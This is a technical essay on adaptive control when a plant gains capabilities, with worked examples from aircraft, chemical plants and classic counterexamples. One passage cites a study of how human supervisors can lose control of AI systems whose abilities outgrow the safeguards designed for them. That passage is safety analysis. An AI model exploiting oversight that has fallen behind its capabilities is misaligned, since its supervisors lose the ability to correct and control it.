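# Adaptive control and system identification when the controlled system keeps gaining capabilities

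## Plants, models and the problem of a plant that gains capabilities

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that adjust their own settings while they run. System identification, a closely related field, involves fitting a mathematical model to a system's recorded inputs and outputs. Both exist because engineers often have to control systems they only partly understand. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the early motivation to autopilots. The fast aircraft of the 1950s flew under such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with constant settings would have worked in only a small part of that range.

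In control engineering, the plant is the system to be controlled, such as an engine, a chemical reactor or an aircraft. The controller, such as a thermostat or a pilot, chooses the plant's inputs based on the outputs it has observed. Using outputs to choose inputs in this way is called feedback, and it connects the plant and controller in a loop in which each affects the other.

Take an aircraft in level flight that burns fuel as it goes. A very bare model of its speed is

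m · dv/dt = u − c · v²

where v is the speed, u the thrust, m the mass and c a number that sets how strongly the air resists. The thrust is the input. The speed is the state, meaning the variable (in richer models, the set of variables) that together with future inputs determines what the plant will do next. The numbers m and c are parameters. Everything else about the equation is its structure: that there is one state and one input, that thrust acts on speed through the mass, that drag grows with the square of speed.

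Suppose the aircraft takes off at 80 tonnes and lands at 60. An extra 40 kilonewtons of thrust accelerates it by 0.5 metres per second squared at the start of the flight and by about 0.67 at the end. By landing, a controller with settings chosen for take-off weight is acting on a plant that responds a third more strongly than the designer assumed.

What counts as a parameter is partly the engineer's choice. Fuel burns at a rate that depends on thrust, so an engineer could add a second equation for the mass and treat m as another state. Treating m as a parameter assumes that it changes much more slowly than the speed does, which is a good assumption when the change comes from burning fuel.

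### Robust control, identification and adaptation

Robust control uses one fixed controller. The designer specifies a bounded set of plants, such as every aircraft of one type between 60 and 80 tonnes, and looks for a single thrust law that performs acceptably for all of them, so the controller does not need to learn in flight. The guarantee holds only for plants in the set, and a wider set usually means a more sluggish controller. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, gives an example in which the delay before the plant responds is uncertain. If the designer can tolerate only a 20-degree variation in the loop's phase margin (its safety margin against oscillation), the loop's crossover frequency, roughly the fastest disturbance it can still correct, can be at most 0.35 divided by the spread of possible delays. If the possible delays span half a second, the limit is 0.7 radians per second,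 or one cycle about every nine seconds.

Constant feedback cannot handle some kinds of uncertainty about the plant. In Åström's running example, the plant's output accumulates its input with an unknown sign: dy/dt = b·u, where b is either +1 or −1. Under the usual feedback rule u = −k·y, the output obeys dy/dt = −b·k·y. The output decays to zero if b and k have the same sign and grows without limit if their signs differ, so no single k works for both values of b. The controller has to apply an input and observe the output to learn the sign.

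One approach is to experiment on the plant first and design the controller afterwards. Åström describes an automatic version of this for industrial controllers. A relay briefly replaces the normal controller, pushing the plant one way when its output is too low and the other way when it is too high. This makes the plant oscillate, and the period and size of the oscillation provide the two numbers that classical tuning rules require. The normal controller then takes over again with its new settings. This is a simple form of system identification. It describes the plant as it was during the experiment, so a person or a diagnostic routine has to decide when to repeat it.

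Adaptive control continues learning about the plant while the controller operates. In the typical arrangement Åström describes, an inner loop contains the plant and an ordinary feedback controller, while an outer loop keeps re-estimating the plant's parameters and recomputing the controller's settings from them. On the aircraft, the outer loop would compare the thrust with the acceleration that followed, revise its estimate of m, and scale later commands to match. Many adaptive controllers therefore perform system identification continuously, whereas in experiment-then-design the fitting stops before the controller is designed.

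An aircraft's controller can handle changing fuel levels without adaptation. The designer prepares a table of controller settings for different fuel levels, and the controller selects from it using the fuel gauge reading. This method, called gain scheduling, works only for changes that the designer foresaw and an instrument measures. Adaptation is for cases where the plant's response is the only evidence of a change.

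*Adaptive Control*, a later set of lecture slides (Åström, 2018), defines the task as learning enough about a process and its environment to control it, but only in a restricted domain and with prior information. The same slides list the crash of the X-15 rocket plane in November 1967 among the disasters of early flight testing. The X-15's adaptive autopilot adjusted the right quantity, the controller's gain (the strength of its response), but did not raise it fast enough.

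The most important prior information is the plant's structure. Annaswamy and Fradkov write the general plant as dx/dt = f(x, θ, u, t), where x is the state, u the input and θ the list of parameters. They explain that adaptive control treats the function f as known and θ as unknown. Learning, in this tradition, means estimating θ accurately, not discovering f.

### Drift, jumps and changes of structure

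A plant can change in ways that put very different demands on a controller of this kind.

The mildest kind of change is slow drift of a parameter. If the aircraft burns its 20 tonnes of fuel over eight hours, it loses about 0.7 kilograms a second. A mass estimate that was right ten minutes ago is now wrong by about 400 kilograms, well under one per cent of the total. Old data become less useful only slowly, so a controller that gives more weight to recent measurements can keep up.

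A parameter can also jump. A firefighting aircraft that releases ten tonnes of water becomes much lighter within seconds. The equation keeps the same state, input and two parameters, but every measurement from before the drop reflects the old value of m, and the controller has to find the new value quickly. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe 1997 work by Narendra and Balakrishnan that starts from this situation. Narendra and Balakrishnan's controller keeps several models of the plant, switches to whichever currently predicts best, and then fine-tunes it.

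A change of structure alters the equation itself. Imagine that the aircraft acquires a new control surface in flight, a panel that can swing out into the airflow and act as a brake. The model becomes

m · dv/dt = u − (c + b · w) · v²

where w is the position of the panel and b its braking effect. There is a new input, w, and a new parameter that had no place in the old equation. Other structural changes add states, as when a fuel tank comes loose and begins to swing, so that speed alone no longer determines what happens next. Others add links between parts that used to be independent. In the linear models that control engineers use most, dx/dt = A·x + B·u, the bookkeeping is exact: a new input adds a column to the matrix B, a new state adds a row and a column to A (and a row to B), and a new link puts a non-zero number where the designer had written zero.

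An adaptive controller built on the old equation can adjust only m and c. If the panel swings out and stays there, that is enough. The fit raises c, the larger c describes the aircraft correctly, and the change of structure has the same effect as a jump in c. If the panel keeps moving, c will seem to move with it, just as quickly and erratically. The controller can keep fitting c to the recent past, but the fit is little help in predicting the next minute, because the model leaves out whatever drives the panel.

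Whether a change counts as a jump or a change of structure therefore depends partly on what the designer foresaw. A designer who expected the panel could have included the term b·w from the beginning with b set to zero. The panel's arrival would then count as a jump in b, though the controller would still need to know where the panel was. The third category is still needed because nobody can write down in advance a term for every input, state and link that might one day appear, and each extra term adds another number to estimate from the same data.

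The panel's effect on control also depends on what moves it. If the controller can command w, it has gained a brake and the aircraft has become easier to control. If something else commands w, the panel's movement is a new disturbance, possibly a large one.

### Capability gains, and what might survive them

A capability gain is a change that lets the plant do something it could not do when it was last measured. The definition covers any such change, however it came about, so a gain can take any of the three forms. Burning fuel is a drift that eventually leaves the aircraft light enough to climb to heights it could not reach at take-off. Dropping the water is a jump that improves the climb at once. The brake panel is a change of structure that allows a steep descent without a build-up of speed. Knowing that a plant has become more capable is therefore little help in judging how hard it now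 is to control.

Because a gain is defined relative to the last measurement, an ability that the plant had all along but that no test brought out does not count as one. The two can look alike to the controller, since both show up as behaviour that the model did not predict. More frequent testing catches gains, but finding hidden abilities requires better tests.

Adaptive control offers guarantees of different strengths. The most basic is that all the signals in the loop stay bounded, so the speed, for example, does not grow without limit. A stronger one is that the gap between the plant's output and the desired output shrinks to zero. A still stronger one, which needs further conditions, is that the estimated parameters converge to the true ones. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that much of the literature works in order of urgency, addressing stability first, then accurate estimation, then optimal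 performance.

All of this assumes a known f. Annaswamy and Fradkov themselves call it an idealization to suppose that only the parameters are uncertain. Real plants also have disturbances, noise, parameters that vary with time, and unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour that the model's structure leaves out. For such plants, the weaker aim is to keep signals bounded and errors proportional to the size of the departure from the ideal. This is reassuring for fuel, because the departure is small and the designer knows roughly how small. For a control surface that nobody expected, the designer has no estimate of the departure and so can't tell how large the errors might be.

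If the plant gains capabilities, these guarantees may well differ in which kinds of change they survive. Whether they survive may also depend on how fast the gains come compared with how fast the controller can measure.

### Process models that fall behind

Safety engineers have seen a version of this problem in accidents. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), any controller, human or automated, needs a process model that represents the current state of what it controls, the relations among the variables, and the ways the process can change. The model may have one or two variables, like a thermostat's, or a great many, like an air traffic controller's. Accidents often happen when the model does not match the process. The model may have been wrong from the start, feedback may be missing or late, or one part of a system may change while the parts that depend on it stay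 the same. The book's example of the last is the Ariane 5 rocket, which flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but reused its inertial reference software. That software contained an assumption that no longer held, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) examines a case closer to capability gain, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Tests had originally shown that the catalyst in a reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor during a restart. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, and during the 2014 restart it reacted with the ethylbenzene. Gas formed, and a protective device closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare system. This also kept the gas from escaping, and the pressure rose until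 the reactor exploded.

In control terms, slow drift in the catalyst's composition had changed the plant's structure by adding a new link, a heat-producing reaction that designers and operators had believed impossible. Leveson adds that the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell installations, so the evidence for a better process model existed before the accident. This is one case, analysed in hindsight by the inventor of the analysis method. It shows how the mechanism works but cannot show how common it is.

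The same worry applies to AI because training and updates can add abilities to a system before the people supervising it revise their understanding of what it can do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's framework to AI systems under human supervision. One route to failure it lists is a supervisor who underestimates the system's abilities and relies on safeguards designed for a weaker one. The paper catalogues possible failures and applies the catalogue to a hypothetical surveillance system. It excludes AI systems that modify their own training or architecture, although a supervisor's process model would presumably become outdated fastest for those systems.

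## What adaptive control assumes about the plant

The guarantees of adaptive control rest on proofs, and even the shortest of these proofs depends on most of the field's assumptions. Take a plant with a single state,

dx/dt = a·x + u

where the designer does not know a. If a is positive, the state grows when left alone. A fixed rule u = −k·x turns the equation into dx/dt = (a − k)·x, which decays if k is larger than a, but a designer who does not know a cannot tell how large k has to be. An adaptive controller raises k while it runs:

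u = −k·x, with dk/dt = γ·x²

The positive number γ, called the adaptation gain, sets how quickly k climbs. It climbs as long as x is away from zero.

### A proof for one unknown number

The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that plays the role of energy and that the designer chooses so that it can never increase. Let k* = a + 1. This gain would make the state decay at a comfortable rate, since with k = k* the plant obeys dx/dt = −x. Now define

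V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

which combines the size of the state with the distance between the gain and k*. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (a − k)·x² + (k − k*)·x² = (a − k*)·x² = −x²

The terms in k cancel, and a − k* equals −1 by definition. V therefore never rises, so x and k stay bounded. Because V cannot fall below zero, the integral of x² over all time is finite, and since x cannot change abruptly, x must go to zero. The controller doesn't use a or k*, which appear only in the proof.

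The proof does not give the final value of k. For this plant we can calculate it, because x² + (k − a)²/γ stays constant. With a = 1, γ = 1, x starting at 1 and k at 0, the state first rises to 1.41 and then decays to zero while k approaches 2.41. Other starting points lead to other final gains. Any k above a holds the state at zero, so the true value of a cannot be determined from a settled loop. Finding it requires persistent excitation, meaning inputs that vary enough, for long enough, to reveal all the unknown parameters.

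Boundedness also doesn't guarantee that the state stays small. With γ = 0.01 instead of 1, the same plant reaches x = 10 before the gain grows large enough to stabilize it.

### What happens when the number moves

The calculation treated k* as a constant. If a varies with time, k* varies with it, and the derivative of V gains a term:

dV/dt = −x² − (k − k*)·(da/dt)/γ

The proof relied on the plant being constant only at this step. When a rises while k is below k*, the new term is positive and V can grow. The risk is greatest when the loop has been quiet, because −x² is then too small to offset the new term.

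Suppose that the loop has settled at k = 2.41 and a jumps from 1 to 5. The state grows, however close to zero it was, until k exceeds 5. It peaks at about 2.6, then decays as k settles near 7.6. The height of the peak depends on the size of the jump and on γ, and hardly at all on how well the loop was performing before the jump. If a then drops back to 1, k stays at 7.6, because this law can only raise it. The original proof applies again after each jump, so x still goes to zero after any finite number of jumps.

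Even slow drift in a can cause repeated surges in x. If a starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the noise-free equations produce surges to about 1.4, a little under 300 time units apart. Between them are long quiet spells in which a catches up with k. Halving the drift rate makes the surges less frequent but no smaller. In a real loop, noise would keep x from falling so low in the quiet spells, so the surges would come sooner and be milder.

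### Four assumptions about structure

The one-state example assumed a lot about the plant. In the 1970s the main design for more general linear plants was model reference adaptive control, which aims to make the plant's output match that of a reference model, a simulated plant with the behaviour the designer wants. Its stability proofs needed four pieces of prior knowledge, which Mårtensson (1985) calls the classical assumptions in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*.

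The designer has to know the plant's order, which is its number of states. In Logemann and Townley's version, an upper bound is enough. The order determines how many adjustable parameters the controller needs, and a controller with too few may have no setting that works.

The designer also has to know the relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. It is one from thrust to an aircraft's speed, since thrust acts directly on acceleration, and two from thrust to distance flown. An engine that takes time to spool up adds one more in either case. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) explains that knowing the relative degree lets the designer keep the error from lagging the parameter mistakes that cause it by more than 90 degrees at any frequency,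 a property on which all the proofs up to then had relied. Physical plants tend to lag by more than this at high frequencies, where models of them are also least accurate.

The sign of the gain is the direction in which the output first moves when the input rises. If the example plant had −u in place of u, the rising k would speed up the state's growth instead of stopping it, and the state would become infinite in finite time.

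The last assumption is that the plant has stable zeros, or is "minimum phase". This means that no hidden state of the plant grows while the controller holds the output constant. An aircraft's altitude under elevator control often violates this assumption. The elevator raises the nose by pushing the tail down, so the aircraft sinks briefly before it climbs. To track altitude exactly, a controller would have to counter the initial sink with larger and larger elevator movements. The altitude would show no error until the elevator reached the limit of its travel.

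All four assumptions concern the plant's structure, so a structural change can violate them even when parameter drifts and jumps do not. For example, the loose fuel tank raises the plant's order, and a new lag between command and actuator raises its relative degree.

### How little prior knowledge is enough

In 1983 the control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured that a controller with only one adaptive variable could not stabilize every plant dx/dt = a·x + b·u without knowing the sign of b. Nussbaum refuted this the same year in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). A simple controller of his type is

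u = k²·cos(k)·x, with dk/dt = x²

As k grows, the cosine changes sign, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, harder each time. To see why this works, multiply the plant's equation by x and integrate:

x²/2 = constant + a·k + b·(integral of k²·cos k)

If k grew without bound, the integral would swing between ever larger positive and negative values and would outgrow a·k. The right-hand side would eventually be negative, whatever the sign of b, which is impossible because it equals x²/2. So k has to level off, which it can do only if x goes to zero. With a = 1, x starting at 1 and k at 0, the state peaks at 2.3 if b is +1 and at 7.1 if b is −1.

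Mårtensson's theorem replaces the assumptions about relative degree and zeros with a much weaker one. If the designer knows an integer l such that some fixed linear controller with l internal states would stabilize the plant, then an adaptive controller can bring the plant's state to zero. The designer need not know which fixed controller would work.

His construction first attaches l integrators to the plant. Any controller with l states is then equivalent to a matrix of constant gains acting on the enlarged plant, so the candidate controllers are points in a space of matrices. The adaptive controller moves along a curve that passes arbitrarily close to every point of that space. Because the growth rates of the closed loop depend continuously on the gains, the stabilizing matrices fill open regions, which the curve enters repeatedly. Progress along the curve depends on the accumulated squares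 of the inputs and outputs, and it slows as the total grows. Eventually the plant settles while the controller is still inside a stabilizing region, and the search ends. If the designer does not know l, the controller can search over values of l as well. A correction and simplification of the journal version, *The order of any stabilizing regulator is sufficient a priori information* (1985), was published in 1993.

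In theory, adaptive control can therefore handle a constant linear plant of unknown structure. Because the curve keeps returning to every region, even a change of structure would only restart the search, provided the plant stayed linear, kept the same inputs and outputs, and then remained constant for long enough.

The drawback is large transients. Mårtensson called his own controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as a proof of existence. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a controller of his type on a one-state plant with a = 1 and b = −1. The output started at 1 and peaked at 300,000. In that design the search advances with the logarithm of the accumulated squared output, so the output has to become very large before the search can leave a bad region. A second search would probably be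 worse because it would start with a larger accumulated total.

Measurement noise is a separate problem. Fu and Barmish added a small ripple, 0.25·sin(100t), to the output measured by a Nussbaum-type controller. The noise never dies away, so k keeps growing and the gain can keep changing sign. They conclude that an arbitrarily small persistent disturbance may destabilize the loop. To get a more usable controller, they restored some prior knowledge by assuming a bound on the plant's order and a closed and bounded set of possible plants. The controller can then work through a finite list of gains, and the state never exceeds a fixed multiple of its initial size. However, the restriction on the set rules out very fast unmodelled dynamics, which turned out to be where conventional adaptive controllers were weakest.

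### The MIT rule

Adaptive controllers had run into trouble with lag long before anyone had a stability proof. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed adjusting each controller parameter θ so as to reduce the squared error e between the plant's output and the model's:

dθ/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂θ)

Annaswamy and Fradkov note that this "MIT rule" can become unstable, especially when there is enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. For example, suppose the plant obeys y″ + y′ + y = θ·r, with a constant command r, and the reference model is the same equation with θ = 1. Once the model has settled, the rule reduces to dθ/dt = −γ·r·(y − r). This adjustment creates a feedback loop with a gain of γ·r², which is stable only if the gain is below 1. With γ = 0.1, the loop is stable for a command of 3, but a command of 4 makes θ oscillate with growing amplitude, although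 neither the plant nor the rule has changed.

In the mid-1960s Butchart, Shackcloth and Parks began to derive the adjustment from a Lyapunov function instead. For a first-order plant, the resulting rule differs only slightly from the MIT rule. In Åström's worked example, the MIT rule multiplies the error by a filtered copy of the command. The Lyapunov rule uses the unfiltered command, which removes the filter's lag from the loop. Proofs for general linear plants followed in 1979 and 1980, and they required the four assumptions.

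### The X-15 accident

The X-15 crash of 15 November 1967 happened before those proofs existed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the only fatal flight accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Only one of the three X-15s carried that system, Honeywell's MH-96. In 1959, a Honeywell engineer had explained the company's principle that, if the gain is high enough, the aircraft will follow a reference model regardless of how effective its elevator is.

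Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, the aircraft drifted off its heading, and just under four minutes into the flight the pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

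Barshi and colleagues blame managers who did not require environmental tests of the experiment, and an aircraft design and ground control that failed to alert the pilot. They list the MH-96 adaptive system as a contributing factor, not the root cause, because it had a known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain and its design let its own failures interfere with the pilot's control. They also conclude that loads from its oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Adams had apparently forgotten to disengage the system when he took manual control, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. NASA (2015) adds that this sustained oscillation, or limit cycle, kept the aircraft from recovering in pitch. Orr told the agency that designers relying on simulation alone might have missed it. His team found it with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper method for approximating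 oscillations in nonlinear loops.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation in Åström's slides, which cite *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), that the logic failed to raise the gain fast enough. NASA's account seems to fit better, at least for the final dive. Oscillation near maximum gain is a sign of too much gain, and the control surfaces became more effective as the air thickened, so the right gain was falling. A surface moving at its top speed also lags behind its command, and a linear model leaves out that lag.

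### The counterexamples of Rohrs and colleagues

By 1980 the theory had its stability proofs, and Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, set about testing what happened when the plant was slightly richer than the designer believed. His best-known example has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is a sluggish plant with one state and a time constant of one second. The second adds two states that die away about fifteen times faster, and the designer ignores them. Engineers do this routinely. The controller is u = k_r·r + k_y·y, with two gains that it adapts so that the output follows a first-order reference model. The gains start at 1.14 and −0.65, values at which the true loop is stable.

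When Rohrs and colleagues applied the command 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t), the output oscillation and the gains grew steadily, and then the loop went violently unstable within a 20-second simulation. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.5 cycles per second), the true plant lags its input by 180 degrees, so the adaptation reinforces the oscillation it is meant to remove. A slightly larger command at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

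A designer can keep dangerous frequencies out of the commands, but disturbances are harder to avoid, and they gave worse results. With a constant command of 2 and an unmeasured ripple of 0.5·sin(8t) on the output, the loop appeared to settle into a small steady error, but k_y was drifting, and after several hundred seconds the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance with no command also caused drift and instability, but took longer. Rohrs and colleagues report that sinusoidal disturbances of any frequency and size cause this drift, and that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size.

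The gain k for the one-state plant from the beginning of this section drifts in the same way. If a constant disturbance d is added to the plant's equation, x settles near d/(k − a). This is never zero, so k grows without bound, and the time it takes to reach any given high gain is proportional to 1/d². In a true one-state plant this does no harm, since every larger gain is stable too. The designer of Rohrs's controller would have thought the same, because every value of k_y below 0.5 gives a stable loop for the first-order model. That model is accurate at the gains where the controller starts, but the real plant has two extra states, and its loop becomes unstable once k_y drifts below about −17.

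In an MIT report version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. Two colleagues had found errors in the original simulations, which were then corrected. The 1985 paper is a little milder and allows for adaptive control where a known stable backup or some other "safety net" is available. In a commentary printed after Rohrs and colleagues' paper, Åström accepted the phenomenon and explained that the gains drift because, under a constant command, the loop has a line of possible resting points and disturbances push the gains along it. Citing the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data", he advised monitoring how informative the signals are and, when they are poor, adding perturbations or switching the adaptation off.

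### Repairs

Most repairs from the 1980s change the adaptation law so that small persistent errors cannot make the gains drift indefinitely. The one-state controller is enough to show how each repair works and what its drawbacks are.

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold δ. Under a constant disturbance d, the gain then stops climbing at about a + d/δ. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and errors below the threshold stay uncorrected.

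Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero, giving dk/dt = γ·x² − σ·k, where σ is a small positive number. This prevents endless drift and lets k come down after a has fallen. But the state of an unstable plant no longer goes to zero, even without disturbances. The gain falls until it equals a, and x settles at √(σ·a/γ), which is 0.1 for a = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.01.

Projection confines the gains to a range chosen in advance. In Rohrs's example, holding k_y above −10 would have stopped its drift well short of −17. Choosing that limit takes some knowledge of the neglected dynamics, and a designer who believed in the first-order model would have seen no reason to set one. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smoothed form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof covers linear plants with constant parameters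 in which sensors measure every state.

The remaining option is to keep the adaptive law unchanged and supply enough excitation. This makes the ideal loop exponentially stable, which lets it tolerate some modelling error. Rohrs and colleagues caution that the tolerable amount may be extremely small. The excitation also has to be mostly at low frequencies, where the model is good, because high-frequency excitation destabilized their loop.

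Adaptation has a smaller role in present-day practice. NASA's Space Launch System rocket adds an adaptive component to a conventional fixed-gain controller. This component raises the gain when the tracking error becomes excessive and lowers it when undesirable frequencies appear. In 2013, engineers flew prototype software on an F/A-18 over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. NASA notes that the fixed controller would need no adaptation if there were no uncertainty about the vehicle or its environment.

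### How slow is slow enough

Leakage also yields a guarantee for a plant that changes. Suppose that a moves no faster than r per unit of time and that k* = a + 1 never exceeds K in size. Repeating the Lyapunov calculation with the leakage term included gives

dV/dt ≤ −x² + (σ·K² + r²/σ)/(2γ)

The best choice of leakage is σ = r/K, and the long-run average of x² is then at most r·K/γ. So to keep the typical size of x below some tolerance E, it is enough that

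r ≤ γ·E²/K

With γ = 1, K = 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, the plant may change by up to about 0.003 per unit of time. At a rate of 1, the same bound allows a typical x of 1.7, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes. The calculation uses only the average of the squared rate, so the plant can change faster for brief periods if they are rare enough.

The condition favours a large γ, since a controller that adapts ten times faster can follow a plant that changes ten times faster. But unmodelled dynamics limit how large γ can be, because fast adaptation excites frequencies at which the model is wrong. Rohrs and colleagues summarize earlier work by Ioannou and Kokotovic, in which the region of stability depends on how much faster the neglected dynamics are than the modelled ones. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky add adaptation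 to a gain-scheduled flight controller and use a different rate condition, proving that all signals stay bounded if the commands vary slowly enough. Slow commands presumably limit how fast the aircraft passes from one flight condition to another.

All these rate conditions assume that a suitable k* always exists, even if its value changes, but a change in the plant's structure can remove it. Suppose the one-state plant's input starts to act through a lagging actuator, so that dx/dt = a·x + v and dv/dt = c·(u − v). With u = −k·x, the loop is stable only if both k and c are larger than a. If the actuator is slower than the plant's own growth (c < a), no value of k works, and an adaptive law that searches only over k will keep raising it forever. A controller with one internal state could still stabilize the plant, so in Mårtensson's terms l has gone from 0 to 1, regardless of how fast a changes.

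## How a fitted model goes out of date

The one-state controller of the last section raised its gain without estimating a. Controllers that do estimate the plant usually compute the gain as if the latest model were exact, which is called certainty equivalence. But the model describes the plant as it was when the data were collected. It goes out of date sooner when the plant changes quickly, and also when the controller works well, because good control tends to produce uninformative data.

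### Least squares with a fading memory

The standard fitting method is least squares. Take a plant that a computer samples and controls at regular steps:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

For any guess at a and b, the model predicts each output from the previous output and input. Least squares picks the guess with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. If a and b may have changed, old errors should count for less, so engineers multiply a squared error that is j steps old by λ^j, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 called the forgetting factor. At λ = 0.99, an error from 100 steps ago counts for 37 per cent as much as a current one, and the effective memory is about 1/(1 − λ) = 100 steps.

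The controller does not have to store this history. Write φ(t) for the pair (y(t), u(t)) and θ̂(t) for the current estimate of (a, b). Recursive least squares, which Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, present as a tutorial, updates a small matrix R and then the estimate:

R(t) = λ·R(t−1) + φ(t)·φ(t)ᵀ

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + R(t)⁻¹·φ(t)·[y(t+1) − φ(t)ᵀ·θ̂(t)]

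The term in square brackets is the latest prediction error. R measures how much evidence the remembered data provide about each combination of a and b. For combinations where R is large, a new error barely changes the estimate. Each step multiplies R by λ and adds the evidence from the latest φ.

The choice of λ is a trade-off, which is easiest to see for a single quantity that the controller measures directly, with noise of variance σ². The estimate is then a weighted average in which a measurement j steps old has weight (1 − λ)·λ^j. Averaging reduces the noise variance to σ²·(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). But if the quantity drifts by δ per step, the average lags behind it by δ·λ/(1 − λ). The mean squared error is the noise variance plus the square of the lag. For σ = 1 it comes to:

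| Drift per step (δ) | Error at λ = 0.9 | Error at λ = 0.99 | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 1 | falls towards 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.985 | 0.93 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.863 | 98.0 | 0.72 | 0.229 |

A longer memory helps only while the plant does not change. Raising the forgetting factor λ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the error to a tenth when there is no drift, but makes it sixteen times larger when the drift per step is one hundredth of the noise level. Even with the best λ, ten times as much drift means about four times as much error. If the drift is steady, the designer can remove the lag by estimating the drift rate as an extra parameter, but this makes the estimates noisier and causes errors when the drift reverses.

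After a jump, a fraction λ^n of the error remains n steps later. It takes 29 steps to fall below 5 per cent at λ = 0.9, and 299 steps at λ = 0.99. Goel and colleagues report that engineers usually find λ by trial and error, typically between 0.99 and 0.9999, and that performance is extremely sensitive to it. That range corresponds to memories of 100 to 10,000 steps. *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) adds a sliding window that drops old data, which gives the designer a second setting for trading speed against accuracy.

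### Persistent excitation

So far the estimator has had one unknown and a useful measurement at every step. With two or more unknowns, even plentiful data may not determine the parameters. Goel and colleagues ran recursive least squares on the noise-free plant y(t+1) = 0.4·y(t) + 0.8·u(t) with a constant input. The prediction error went to zero, but the estimates settled on wrong values. With an input of 1, the output settles at 4/3, and after that any estimates (a, b) of the two coefficients that satisfy (4/3)·a + b = 4/3 predict perfectly. One such pair is a = 1, b = 0, which describes a plant whose input has no effect.

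Persistent excitation prevents this. The inputs are persistently exciting if there is a fixed window length and a positive number α such that, in every window of that length, the sum of (v·φ)² is at least α for every unit vector v. (The definition also requires an upper bound on the sum.) Every window then contains information about every combination of the parameters. A single sine wave is enough to estimate two parameters, and white noise is enough for any number. If the inputs are persistently exciting and there is no noise, the estimates converge to the true values. The error shrinks like λ^t if λ is below 1, but only like 1/t if λ = 1.

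Goel and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed noise-free plant, the prediction error goes to zero whether or not the excitation persists, so good predictions are a poor reason to stop exciting the plant. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) likewise concludes that, when a controller fades out its excitation, a rule based only on the prediction error cannot guarantee that the estimates converge.

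Whether excitation has to be persistent depends partly on whether the plant changes. Lai, Panagou and Bernstein (2025), in *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation*, modify recursive least squares so that its pull towards the initial guess fades to zero, and prove that the estimates then converge under weaker conditions. Weaker conditions are enough for fixed parameters because the estimator has to find them only once, but if the parameters keep changing, the estimator needs a continuing supply of informative data to track them.

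### Forgetting without learning

A controller with a forgetting factor discards evidence at a constant rate, whether or not new evidence replaces it. With one unknown parameter, φ = 1 and λ = 0.99, R settles at 100 and each new measurement has a weight of 1 per cent. If the plant then goes quiet and φ is zero for 500 steps, the estimate stays where it was but R decays to 0.66. When the signal returns, the first measurement has a weight of 61 per cent, so the estimate jumps most of the way to the value implied by one noisy reading, a problem engineers call windup.

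In a feedback loop, poor estimates lead to poor control, and the result can be bursting: long quiet spells broken by short, violent transients. Brian Anderson analysed the phenomenon in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) and proposed inputs with rich spectra as the remedy. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple case. The plant is

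y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + d + u(t)

where d is a constant disturbance that the model leaves out. The controller estimates θ and applies u = −θ̂·y + r, which would bring the output to the setpoint r in one step if the model were right. The loop has a resting point at which the output equals r exactly and the estimate is wrong by d/r. With θ = 1.5, r = 1 and d = 0.9, the estimate is 2.4. At a constant output, the estimator cannot tell a constant disturbance from a larger θ, and the two errors cancel.

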